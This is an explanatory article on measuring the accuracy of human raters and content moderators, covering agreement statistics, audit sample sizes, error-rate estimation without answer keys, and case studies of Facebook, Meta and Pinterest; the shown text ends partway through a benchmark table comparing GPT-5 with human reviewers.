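# How organisations check the human raters whose labels serve as ground truth

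## What it means to measure a rater who is the ground truth

In machine learning, ground truth is the labels that developers treat as correct when they train or score a model. Some of these labels come from instruments and records, but many come from people. Moderators decide whether a post breaks a rule, radiologists mark scans, lawyers sort documents, and contractors say which of two chatbot answers is better. People who do this work are raters, also called annotators, labellers, reviewers, assessors and graders in the literature.

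The usual way to score a model is to hold back part of the labelled data during training and then count how often the model's output matches the held-back labels. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) points out that systematic flaws in the labels are hard to find this way, because the held-back labels come from the same process as the training labels. A model that reproduces its raters' mistakes can score better than one that avoids them. To see how often researchers guard against this, Geiger and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 papers on applied machine learning from 2013 to 2018. They judged that 45 involved making new human labels, and only six of those reported that several people had labelled the same items.

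Raters need scoring too, but it is hard to find something to score them against. An organisation can compare a rater's labels with those of a more senior person, a colleague or the same rater on another day, or with answers that experts have already settled. Each of these standards is itself a human judgement, so the comparison is less useful when both sides make the same mistakes.

### Reliability and validity

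*Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, a post by Google data scientists on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, uses a bathroom scale to explain two ideas from the social sciences. A measure is reliable if it gives similar answers under similar conditions, as a scale does when it shows the same weight every time. A measure is valid to the extent that differences in the thing of interest cause the differences in the readings. A scale that is always five pounds off can be reliable, but it is less valid than an accurate one, and using it to measure height would give consistent readings of the wrong quantity. For raters, reliability is how consistently they give the same item the same label. Validity is how far the label captures what it is supposed to capture, such as whether a post breaks the rule.

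Raters can agree completely and all be wrong, as four experienced fingerprint examiners were in a case that the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General investigated. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, an examiner at the FBI Laboratory identified a fingerprint on a bag of detonators as that of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Two more FBI examiners agreed, and so did an outside expert whom Mayfield's own lawyers had selected. The Spanish police then traced the print to an Algerian man, and the FBI withdrew its identification of Mayfield, who had spent two weeks in jail.

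As many as ten details in the print corresponded in position to details in Mayfield's, so it would have confused almost any examiner. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General called this similarity extremely unusual and attributed it partly to the search system, which looks for the closest resemblances among the prints of more than 47 million people. The later examiners also knew the first examiner's answer, and a panel of outside fingerprint experts concluded that this had "tainted" their examinations. The Laboratory responded by announcing blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion, with decoy non-matches among the cases.

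*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) traces labelling errors to three sources. Some come from the item, such as a blurred image or an ambiguous sentence that misleads everyone. Others come from the rater, who may lack medical knowledge or lean towards one answer, and the rest come from passing tiredness or distraction. Chew and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 500 pairs of sentences, in which four raters had judged whether one sentence followed from the other and had reviewed the labels blind two months later. Errors varied much more from item to item (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale) than from rater to rater (0.30) or between occasions (0.22). But the researchers had to count any departure from the consensus label as an error, so an item on which all four raters made the same mistake was recorded as correct. The analysis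 therefore leaves out the kind of error that the fingerprint examiners made.

### Counting one rater's errors

Suppose for the moment that a perfect reference label exists for every item, a reference label being the one that counts as correct when scoring raters or models. A rater goes through 10,000 posts, of which 200 break a rule. The rater finds 160 of the 200 and wrongly flags 98 innocent posts. A table of this kind is a confusion matrix:

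| | Breaks the rule | Does not break it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater flags it | 160 (true positives, TP) | 98 (false positives, FP) | 258 |
| Rater passes it | 40 (false negatives, FN) | 9,702 (true negatives, TN) | 9,742 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The same four counts give several very different pictures of the rater:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 98.6% |
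| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 62% |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.69 |
| Estimated prevalence | (TP + FP) / all items | 2.58%, against a true 2% |

Recall is the share of real violations that the rater caught, and precision is the share of the rater's flags that were right. The accuracy figure is high mainly because violations are rare. A rater who passed every post without reading it would be 98% accurate, with a recall of zero. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* similarly describes an observer who always answers "No" and still agrees with a colleague on 80 of 100 cases.

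Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. The rater flags 2.58% of posts, and 2% are truly positive. If the flags were unrelated to the truth, both would be "yes" for 0.0258 × 0.02 of the posts and "no" for 0.9742 × 0.98, so they would agree on about 95.5%. Observed agreement is 98.6%, which is 69% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, so kappa is 0.69. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for worse. Researchers often describe ranges of kappa in words, and the most common scale calls 0.69 "substantial", even though this rater is wrong in 38% of flags and misses a fifth of the violations. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, notes that the thresholds for these words are not universally accepted.

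The prevalence figure, which an organisation would publish to show how much of its content breaks the rules, is 29% too high here. It also understates real change. If the number of violations fell by half and the rater kept judging content the same way, flags would drop from 258 to 179, so measured prevalence would fall by only 31%. Precision would drop from 62% to 45%, though the rater had got no worse. Precision is therefore a poor way to compare raters who work on queues with different prevalence.

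### Agreement with a checker is not accuracy

In practice nobody has the perfect reference label. A checker supplies the second opinion, and the organisation reports how often the two agree.

If two raters are each right on 90% of yes/no items and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of items and both are wrong on 1%. They agree on 82%, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. If they instead make all the same errors, they agree on 100% of items but are still right on only 90%. Their agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct. When the independent raters agree, their answer is right about 99% of the time, compared with 90% for the raters who share their errors.

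Passonneau and Carpenter argue in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014) that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. In agreement statistics, they write, "two wrongs make a right", because annotators who make the same mistake count as agreeing. One of them had helped build a collection of texts with names marked, and found that different annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names.

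Correcting for chance does not remove the problem, since two people who share every error have a kappa of 1. Kappa can also be low for accurate raters when most items belong to one class. The two independent raters above, if they are 90% accurate on positives and negatives alike, have a kappa of 0.64 when half the items are positive but only about 0.25 when 95% of the items belong to one class. Geiger and colleagues ran into this when student labellers searched papers for details such as whether the researchers had screened their crowdworkers. On that question the students' first answers matched the final label 84% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle many raters and missing labels, was only 0.097. They advise strongly against relying on alpha for data as lopsided as theirs.

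The effect on precision and recall is more serious, because people read those figures as measures of quality. If the rater with 80% recall and 62% precision is compared with an equally good checker who errs independently, instead of with a perfect reference, each will flag 258 posts and they will agree on about 129 of them. The rater's measured recall and precision are then both 50%. Against a checker who shares all the rater's errors, both figures are 100%. An organisation that saw only these results could not tell whether a mediocre rater had been paired with an independent checker or a like-minded one, and it would probably prefer the like-minded one.

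Medical statisticians have studied the same distortion in diagnostic tests. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five imperfect tests on 500 people, then analysed the data as if one of them were perfect, though it detected only about 65% of infections. The other tests looked at least 10% worse at clearing healthy people than they were, because each infection they caught and the supposed gold standard missed was counted as a false alarm. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Survey Equivalence*, observe that adding random noise to human labels likewise lowers a classifier's measured score, even though the classifier has not changed. They propose asking how many human raters it would take to predict another rater's label as well as the classifier does.

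A more senior checker makes the reference more valid if seniority brings better knowledge of the rule. Seniority helps less with errors that come from a shared training course or an ambiguous policy. The Google data scientists say expert labels have the same limits as any others: experts make mistakes, some items are ambiguous, and concepts shift. They suggest measuring how consistent the experts are with each other before using them to judge other raters, and then measuring agreement between the experts and those raters, which they call cross-replication reliability.

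### What the usual checks find

A common check is to regularly have someone review a sample of decisions again. According to *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), either peers or a dedicated quality team can do this, and large samples are expensive but are the simplest way to get sound statistics. Recall is hard to estimate this way when violations are rare. A random 500 of the 10,000 posts would contain about ten violations, of which the rater missed about two, so the sample would give a good estimate of accuracy but a very poor one of recall. Reviewing only the flagged posts measures only precision, because the 40 misses are among the 9,742 posts that the rater passed. A random 500 of those would contain two misses on average, and none about one time in eight.

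*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluator METR and others, gives matching advice for automated graders. It recommends reviewing a sample of what the grader did not flag and keeping the human raters blind to its output. Sampling flagged and unflagged items at different rates, as lawyers do in document review, reduces the amount of human review needed.

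Seeded items avoid the rarity problem. The organisation slips items with known reference labels into a rater's normal queue, a practice that TSPA calls reverse quality sampling, and counts how many the rater handles correctly. A hundred seeded violations measure recall about as precisely as a random sample of 5,000 posts would at 2% prevalence. Even so, if a rater catches 80 of the hundred, the 95% confidence interval for their recall is roughly 72% to 88%. The seeded items must look like ordinary work, and TSPA points out that this is difficult where reviewers consult a user's history or where an old case involved a danger that has since passed. Old cases may also differ from what raters now see. The method depends on a golden set, a collection of items that experts have labelled as the standard. Organisations will tend to choose items whose answers they are sure of, so the results probably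 overstate how well raters handle ambiguous cases.

In independent double rating, two people label the same item without seeing each other's answer. Any disagreement is then settled by discussion or by a more senior person, a step called adjudication. Two raters with 80% recall and independent errors will disagree on about 2.6% of the posts above. If the adjudicator always decides correctly, 192 of the 200 violations get the right label, and both raters miss the other eight. If the two raters share every error, no disagreement reaches the adjudicator and recall stays at 80%, and real pairs fall somewhere between these two cases.

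The method worked fairly well in Geiger and colleagues' own project. At least four people labelled each of their 200 papers. On average, the labellers all gave the same first answer 48% of the time, and an individual's first answer matched the final label 73% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one person noticed a passage the others had missed, and the others changed their answers once they saw it. Disagreements over how to read a rule would be harder to settle.

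Having the same person label an item again, weeks later and with the first label hidden, measures only how consistent that person is. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, argue for reporting this alongside agreement between people, as a measure of how stable the labels are. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person who relabelled news texts by topic reached an alpha of about 0.80 with their own earlier labels, while the language model GPT-4o reached 0.93. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single expert corrected the grammatical analysis of medieval Latin documents and agreed with their own earlier part-of-speech labels 99.3% of the time. The paper warns that a second annotator might have labelled differently, and that the comparison used recurring phrases, where consistency is easiest. Repeating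 the task exposes slips, but a rater who misunderstands the rule the same way every time will still agree perfectly with their earlier labels.

Using appeals to check raters adds little work, because the organisation has to review them anyway. TSPA considers appeals informative mainly about false positives, and warns that the decisions people appeal often differ from decisions in general. Suppose that half of the 98 users whose posts the rater wrongly flagged appeal, and a tenth of the 160 whose posts the rater rightly flagged. That makes 65 appeals, of which 49, or 75%, should succeed, although only 38% of the flags were wrong. The same rater could have a different success rate if users were more or less willing to appeal. Few appeals would concern the 40 violations the rater missed, because their authors have no reason to complain. TSPA does consider appeals a good guide to which issues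 users care about.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Instead of relying on a senior checker, an organisation can estimate each rater's error rates statistically. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this when nobody knows the true answers. They had in mind patient records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and write down different things.

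A simplified case shows how raters' accuracy can be calculated from how often they agree, without an answer key. Suppose three raters answer yes/no items, each with a fixed chance of being right, and their errors are independent. For any two raters, (2 × agreement rate − 1) = (2 × first rater's accuracy − 1) × (2 × second rater's accuracy − 1). The three pairs give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If raters A and B agree on 82% of items, and each agrees with C on 74%, then A and B must be right 90% of the time and C 80%, provided that all three do better than guessing.

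The full method estimates a separate error rate for each rater in each true category, so it can distinguish someone who flags too much from someone who flags too little. It starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how common each category is and how each rater errs. It then uses those estimates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. The result can differ from the majority vote. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two weaker raters choose category 1 and a stronger rater chooses category 2, which is also four times as common. The method gives category 1 a probability of 11%. In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), the method recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points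 more often than majority voting did. However, the simulated raters erred independently, as the method requires.

When raters share errors, the results can be badly misleading. Suppose A and B are each right 80% of the time and share every mistake, while C is right 90% of the time and errs independently. A and B then agree on everything, and each agrees with C on 74% of items. The same three equations give A and B an accuracy of 100% and C, the best of the three, an accuracy of 74%. Torrance (1994) found this pattern in the medical version of the problem, where the method underestimates the error rates of observers whose errors are correlated and overestimates those of independent observers. Torrance considered the danger greatest where the condition is rare and false positives are common, which is true of much content moderation.

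*Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of genetic tests, found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. The assumption that errors are independent looks harder to defend for human raters, since ambiguous items mislead many of them at once. Keddie and colleagues recommend models that allow for correlated errors even when researchers are unsure whether there are any, because the loss of precision is small. Those models still rely on Dawid and Skene's assumption that every item has one true category. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) describes Dawid and Skene's 1979 model as treating each rater's answer as a noisy signal of that single truth. If two groups of raters read the same item differently and both have good reasons, the model cannot represent that and will count at least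 one group as mistaken.

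## Facebook's moderators: auditors who are audited in turn

In early 2019 about 15,000 people reviewed posts for Facebook, most of them working for outside contractors. They decided which posts stayed up, and Facebook also used labels from human reviewers to train its classifiers and to estimate how much violating content people saw. Facebook checked its reviewers with a nested audit, in which each level re-rates a sample of the decisions made by the level below. Ellen Silver, the company's vice president of operations, wrote in *Hard Questions* (2018) that it audited a sample of decisions every week and that "our auditors are even audited on a regular basis."

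*The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) describes how the chain of audits worked at a site in Phoenix, Arizona, that the contractor Cognizant ran for Facebook. It draws on interviews with a dozen current and former employees. A Facebook spokeswoman said their stories did not reflect the day-to-day experience of most of its contractors, in Phoenix or elsewhere.

### How the audit worked

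A moderator whom Newton calls Miguel made about 1,500 decisions a week, spending less than 30 seconds on each. Facebook selected 50 or 60 of these decisions at random, between 3% and 4%. A quality assurance worker, who was also a Cognizant employee and earned a dollar an hour more than Miguel, re-rated the sample. Facebook's own full-time staff then audited a subset of the quality assurance worker's decisions, and the two checks determined the accuracy score.

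Facebook set a target of 95%. Cognizant had never held that level for long. Its score was usually in the high 80s or low 90s, and was about 92% when the article appeared. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, admitted in November 2018 that moderators got more than a tenth of their decisions wrong. The target also applied to individual moderators, who could lose their jobs if they fell below 95%.

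Moderators first decided whether a post broke the rules and then chose which rule it broke. A moderator who rightly removed a post but chose the wrong rule was marked as having made an error. This makes sense if the labels are later used to train a classifier for one kind of violation, such as hate speech. But a moderator who scored 92% may have wrongly removed or left up fewer than 8% of posts, since some of the errors were correct removals under the wrong rule.

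### What 55 audited decisions can show

Suppose the audit finds four errors in 55 decisions, a score of 92.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the moderator's long-run accuracy is roughly 82% to 98%, so one week's audit is too small to distinguish a moderator who comfortably meets the target from one who falls far below it.

With 55 audited decisions, two errors give a score of 96.4% and three give 94.5%, so a moderator can afford two. The chance of missing the target in any one week is then:

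| Moderator's long-run accuracy | Chance of a weekly score below 95% |
|---|---|
| 97% | 23% |
| 95% | 52% |
| 92% | 83% |
| 90% | 92% |

A moderator whose true accuracy was exactly on target would miss the target in about half of all weeks, and one two points above it would still miss it in almost one week in four.

The audit measured the whole site's accuracy much more precisely than any one moderator's. About 1,000 people moderated content in Phoenix. If Facebook sampled 55 decisions a week from each, it had 55,000 in total, and the margin of error on a score of 92% was only about 0.2 percentage points. Sampling error therefore did not explain Cognizant's shortfall, though the same data were weak grounds for dismissing a moderator over one bad week.

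Small samples also make it hard to tell what kind of mistakes a moderator makes. If a fifth of the posts in the queue break a rule, an audit of 55 contains about 11 violations. A moderator who caught nine of them would have a measured recall of 82%, with a confidence interval from 48% to 98%.

Samples this small are common in data labelling. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) reports that projects usually have experts inspect only a subset of the labels, and mostly choose its size without regard to statistical power. The paper recommends deciding how precise the estimate has to be, then calculating the sample size from that. The usual approximation for this size is 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d², where p is the expected accuracy and d is the margin of error. To measure an accuracy of 92% to within two percentage points, Facebook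 would have needed about 700 audited decisions, or 13 weeks of audits.

Klie and colleagues instead propose acceptance sampling, which manufacturers use to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. The inspector checks a fixed number of items and accepts the batch if the number of faults stays within a limit. This produces a decision with known risks of being wrong. Because the method doesn't estimate a precise error rate, it can need up to 50% fewer items for the same statistical guarantees.

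When applied to individuals, the Phoenix target in effect passed moderators who made no more than two errors in a sample of 55 decisions. It seldom passed a moderator whose accuracy was 90%, but it failed half of those who were exactly on target. Raising the limit to five errors would fail only about 6% of on-target moderators, but it would also pass the 90% moderator in about half of all weeks. No limit works well for both with so few decisions. A sample of about 230 with a limit of 17 errors would fail the on-target moderator about 5% of the time and pass the 90% moderator about 10% of the time, but it would require roughly four weeks of audits.

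### "Only judged by agreement"

Miguel had a different complaint, which a larger sample would not fix. Miguel told Newton that accuracy was "only judged by agreement", so if the moderator and the auditor both let an obvious heroin sale stand, the decision counted as correct.

The re-check by Facebook's staff partly addresses this if they also check decisions on which the moderator and the quality worker agreed. Suppose the two agree on 92% of decisions. Staff re-rate a random sample of the agreed decisions and another of the disputed ones. They find 3% of the agreed decisions wrong and side with the moderator in a quarter of the disputed ones. The moderators were then right on about 91% of all decisions (0.92 × 0.97 + 0.08 × 0.25). The overall score hardly changes from 92%, but the staff have learned that nearly 3% of all decisions were mistakes the first check missed, which they could not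 have found by re-rating only the disputed decisions.

A check from outside the site was especially useful because staff there sometimes made up their own rules. Three former moderators said that when Facebook's standards did not explicitly cover erotic images of choking, a team leader decided that they could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the skin. Moderators and quality workers who followed this rule would have agreed with each other even if it was not what Facebook wanted.

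However, the chain of audits ends with Facebook's staff. If they misread a policy in the same way as the contractors, all three levels agree and the score is perfect. An outside advisory group considered the audit well designed "if executed as described", according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019).

Newton's interviews suggest that the audits were messy in practice. Moderators could appeal when they were marked wrong, which they called getting the point back, and they had good reason to do so every time. They had no reason to appeal when a quality worker had wrongly agreed with them, so appeals could only raise scores. Cognizant later required a more knowledgeable colleague to approve each appeal first. Some moderators also lobbied quality workers in person, against the rules, and one former quality worker described five or six attempts at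 intimidation in a year. Moderators who had lost too many points could ask Facebook for a final decision, but Facebook did not always get through the backlog before Cognizant fired them.

Some direct evidence suggests that agreement between annotators can be a poor guide to correctness. *Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) examines a project in which two companies labelled memes for 22 persuasion techniques, such as name-calling and appeals to fear. Two people labelled each meme independently, then settled on a joint answer with a third. Every week, an expert in argumentation re-labelled 100 of the finished memes. In the larger team, annotators did not reliably agree more with the expert in weeks when they agreed more with each other. That comparison covers only about 13 weeks, so it could have missed a moderate relationship.

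Annotators agreed more with the expert when they discussed their answers. Individual annotators' kappa with the expert ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 across the weeks, while the joint answers reached 0.46 to 0.61. The expert's labels may also contain errors, since the team only informally checked a subsample of them.

### When the rule itself changes

Even a perfect auditor needs to know which rule applied when the moderator made the decision. Newton lists four sources that moderators in Phoenix had to consider:

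- Facebook's public guidelines
- its longer internal guidelines, which had absorbed a 15,000-word document of answers to difficult questions
- discussions among the moderators themselves
- posts on Workplace, Facebook's internal social network

Official policy changes usually came every other Wednesday, and smaller pieces of guidance almost daily. In January 2019, for example, Facebook told moderators to take a recent break-up into account when someone expressed hatred of a gender. "I hate all men" still broke the rules, but not if the writer had just left a boyfriend, so a label that had been correct in December could now be an error.

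During breaking news, the guidance could change within hours. After the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers told moderators to remove a video, then told them a few hours later to leave it up. Workplace ranked posts by engagement instead of by date, and six current and former employees said they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top of their feed. Auditors would have counted these errors against the moderators, even though the way Facebook distributed its rules had caused them.

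This also limits how much an organisation can gain by collecting more data. The 13 weeks of audits needed to measure one moderator precisely would have spanned about six rounds of official policy changes. Auditors can reduce the problem by judging each decision against the rule in force at the time and by replacing seeded items whose answers are out of date. Disagreement can also point to a fault in the policy. Silver wrote that judgements can vary when policies are not prescriptive enough. If many moderators get the same kind of post wrong, rewriting the rule may help more than retraining them.

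### When an expert should step in

Bassi and colleagues also studied the effect of feedback from their expert, who met the annotators every week to go through mistakes and answer questions. Across the two teams, the expert found 1,102 missed techniques, 706 that the annotators had marked but the expert considered absent, and 193 where they had marked the right passage but named the wrong technique. Errors in the larger team fell significantly after the first week. Feedback seemed to work best on techniques that annotators had wrongly marked. These errors came in bursts and usually subsided after a meeting, while missed techniques persisted. The researchers suggest that wrong labels come from misunderstood definitions, which an expert can explain, while misses may come from overload or lapses of attention. They had no control group, however, so they cannot separate the effect of feedback from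 that of practice.

If moderators follow the same pattern, auditing and then coaching them would improve precision more than recall. The smaller gain in recall would matter a lot on a platform where missed violations stay visible.

Since expert time is expensive, Bassi and colleagues modelled how long annotators should work alone between expert visits. Their model assigns a cost to each undetected error and each visit, then finds the interval with the lowest total cost. During a visit, the expert checks a batch of decisions, finds Z errors and discusses them with the annotators, whose error rate then falls from p to p / (1 + bZ), where b measures how much they learn from each error. In the researchers' example, b is 0.00046 and the expert checks 362 decisions. If annotators start with an error rate of 80%, the expert finds about 290 errors and the rate drops to about 71%. At an error rate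 of 80%, the model recommends that the expert return after 294 decisions, or about 80 memes.

The researchers estimated that visits timed in this way would cost 4,716 units, about 14% less than the 5,469 for the regular visits they actually made. They warn against taking the comparison literally, because they did not run the project both ways. The actual error rate also jumped in two of the sessions, which cannot happen in a model where feedback only reduces errors. The general idea of checking people more when they are new or struggling is still useful for an audit like Facebook's.

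### CLARA: estimating reviewers' errors from their disagreements

Facebook also assessed reviewers statistically, using a system called CLARA (Confidence of Labels and Raters). The system, which Nguyen, Shi and colleagues describe in *CLARA* (2020), extends Dawid and Skene's method for estimating error rates without an answer key. Facebook also used it to measure how common violations were and to decide which items needed another look.

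CLARA starts with a set of items, the labels that different reviewers gave them and, where available, scores from machine-learning classifiers. From these it estimates four things together:

- the prevalence of each category
- a confusion matrix for each reviewer
- the true label of each item
- the range of classifier scores typical of each category

It does this by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly draws a plausible value for each unknown quantity, taking the current values of the others as given. If an item is violating in 90% of the draws, CLARA gives it a 90% probability of violating.

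The confusion matrices can be used to correct the prevalence figure. The rater in the earlier example caught 80% of violations, wrongly flagged 1% of innocent posts, and flagged 2.58% of all posts. The true prevalence is therefore (0.0258 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 2%. Nguyen and colleagues report that CLARA's estimates of violation rates stayed unbiased when the quality of the reviewers changed.

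CLARA also saves work by requesting another review only when its confidence in a label is below a threshold, say 95%. Suppose 10% of the items in a queue are violations, and each reviewer catches 80% of violations and clears 95% of innocent items. If the first reviewer passes an item, it is about 98% likely to be innocent, so the review can stop. If the first reviewer flags it, it is only 64% likely to be a violation, so CLARA sends it to a second reviewer. A second flag raises that probability to 97%. If the second reviewer passes the item, the probability falls to 27%, and the item goes to a third. A majority vote among three people would need at least two reviews for every item.

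In production, CLARA needed up to 20% fewer reviews than majority voting, according to a company blog post by Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation* (2020). The post also shows that CLARA was more accurate than randomly allocating the same number of labels, but that test used simulated true labels and simulated mistakes.

The 97% in the example holds only if the two reviewers err independently. If they share errors, CLARA stops too early. The blog post acknowledged part of this problem when it said that people's mistakes often depend on how difficult the item is.

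The researchers addressed this problem two years later in *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) with Theodon, which the company also put into production. While CLARA gives each reviewer a single confusion matrix, Theodon lets the reviewer's chance of catching a violation, and of clearing an innocent item, change with the classifier's score. A reviewer might catch 95% of the violations that the classifier scores as obvious and only 60% of those it scores as doubtful. Theodon fits these relationships with Gaussian processes, which estimate smooth curves without fixing their shape beforehand.

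The classifier score also determines which items reviewers label. Violations often make up less than 0.1% of content, so a random sample of 10,000 items would contain fewer than ten. The company therefore samples more heavily from items the classifier scores as likely violations, and weights the results to correct for this. Each item typically gets at most three labels, too few to show its difficulty, so the score serves as a substitute. On public datasets, Theodon improved on the best existing methods by 1–4% on a combined measure of precision and recall.

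Theodon can account for errors that reviewers share on items the classifier finds difficult, but after adjusting for the classifier's score, it treats their errors as independent. If the classifier and all three reviewers missed a new slang term for a drug, Theodon would label the post as innocent with high confidence. A Facebook employee who knew the term might catch the mistake when re-checking the post, so the two approaches work better together than either does alone.

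### What Meta has said in 2025 and 2026

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, still audits its reviewers. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls*, updated in November 2024, describes a regular audit of a sample of reviewers' decisions but gives no sample size, target or score.

In December 2025 Meta began to publish a related figure, the precision of its enforcement, which it measures by having people re-label a sample of the content it has acted on. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures combine the decisions of human reviewers and automated systems, so they do not show how accurate the reviewers are. They also leave out violations that Meta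 missed.

Meta acknowledges in *Precision* (2025) that the people who label these samples also make mistakes, and says it "may have" two people review a sample, with a third to break ties. If a single labeller reviews each sample and is wrong 5% of the time in each direction, a measured precision of 91% corresponds to a true precision of about 96%. With two reviewers and a tiebreaker who all err independently at that rate, the true figure would be about 92%. Meta does not say how often it uses the second reviewer or how often the two disagree.

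Meta's reports show that changes in how reviewers work can alter its published figures. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (Meta, 2026) gives the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram as 0.09–0.11% of views, up from 0.06–0.07% the quarter before. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and review workflows, which changed how people labelled the samples. If that is right and the new labels are more accurate, the earlier figure missed about a third of the violating views. The checks Meta (2022) described to its outside accountants, such as computing each metric twice, would not have caught such an error, because they test the calculations, not the labels.

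AI is replacing many of Meta's reviewers. By June 2026 it was doing half of the company's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Before Meta deploys a system, it compares the system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers", according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Human experts therefore still supply the reference labels, but Meta gives no figure for how often they agree with each other.

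Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes Meta's claim that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Employees told the Guardian that the systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts they should leave up. Both accounts could be true, since accuracy can improve on average while getting worse on the hardest cases. The claimed improvement is also small in absolute terms. If human reviewers are wrong on 8% of decisions, 13% fewer mistakes would lower that to about 7%. A difference of one percentage point is hard to establish unless the reference labels are very good.

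Meta is also starting to use AI to measure prevalence, and announced in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect this. The next report showed nudity and sexual activity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credited to language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. But Meta probably changed its method of measurement over the same period. If the models that remove content and those that measure what remains miss the same violations, the figure will not include them. To find them, Meta would need people to label a random sample without seeing the models' answers.

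## Pinterest: one expert-labelled set for scoring people and models

Pinterest, a platform for collecting and sharing images, already measures prevalence with AI, which Meta is only starting to do. Pinterest used to have three people label each item in a sample and took the majority label. A language model now labels the items, and the company scores both the model and its human reviewers against a golden set labelled by its own specialists. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*.

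### Whose label counts

The researchers rank the sources of labels in what they call the "Pyramid of Truth". From most to least trusted, these are:

- policy experts, who write the policy and have the final say on what it means
- specialists, whom the paper calls subject matter experts and who label the golden set
- leads, experienced reviewers who oversee the main workforce
- the main workforce, made up of large teams of reviewers, language models and other machine-learning models

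Specialists' labels are expensive, so the golden set stays small. Pinterest has specialists decide the correct labels and then treats those as fixed, whereas Facebook's CLARA estimates the correct labels from how reviewers disagree.

Pinterest measures reliability by computing kappa between reviewers, and correctness by comparing each reviewer's labels with the golden set. A low kappa suggests that the policy is ambiguous or that training has failed, so it triggers a review. If reviewers agree with each other but not with the golden set, they have probably all misread the policy in the same way. Suppose two reviewers have a kappa of 0.9, but both pass most of the drawings that the specialists marked as violations. Having two reviewers rate more of the same items would not reveal this mistake, but retraining the team on drawings might fix it.

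The same pattern would appear if the reviewers had read the policy correctly and the specialists had not. Inter-reviewer kappa and golden-set scores cannot distinguish these two cases.

### How the set grows

Candidates for the golden set come from user reports, the samples Pinterest draws to measure prevalence, and other streams. Pinterest turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. A model then uses the embedding to predict how likely the item is to be in the golden set already. The least likely items go to the specialists first, so if the set contains hundreds of beach photographs and no anatomical drawings, the drawings take priority over more beach photographs.

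Once the specialists have labelled a batch, Pinterest publishes a new version of the set and automatically rescores its reviewers and models. Older versions stay unchanged, and each label belongs to a particular version of the policy, so engineers can repeat an old test exactly.

Pinterest checks how varied the set is by dividing images into 256 visual clusters and counting how many clusters appear in the set. It also measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the set's mix of clusters differs from that of live content. Pinterest expects a difference because it deliberately includes more rare content and edge cases than users normally see. The cluster count is a fairly weak test, because a set of 256 items could score 100% with one item in each cluster, and images that look alike can need different labels.

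### The benchmark on adult content

Tian and colleagues used a golden set of adult content, with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative items, to compare people with language models. They tested some models with two prompts, one tuned to limit false positives and the other to balance the two kinds of error. The results are in percentage points relative to a single non-expert reviewer:

| | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Informedness |
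|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three non-experts | +2.5 | +4.0 | −2.8 | +3.4 | +6.8 |
| GPT-5, few false positives | −1.0 | −10.3 | −0.5 | −6.8 | −9.8 |
| GPT-5, balanced | −8.2 | +13.5 | +16.5 | +3.1 | −3.0 |
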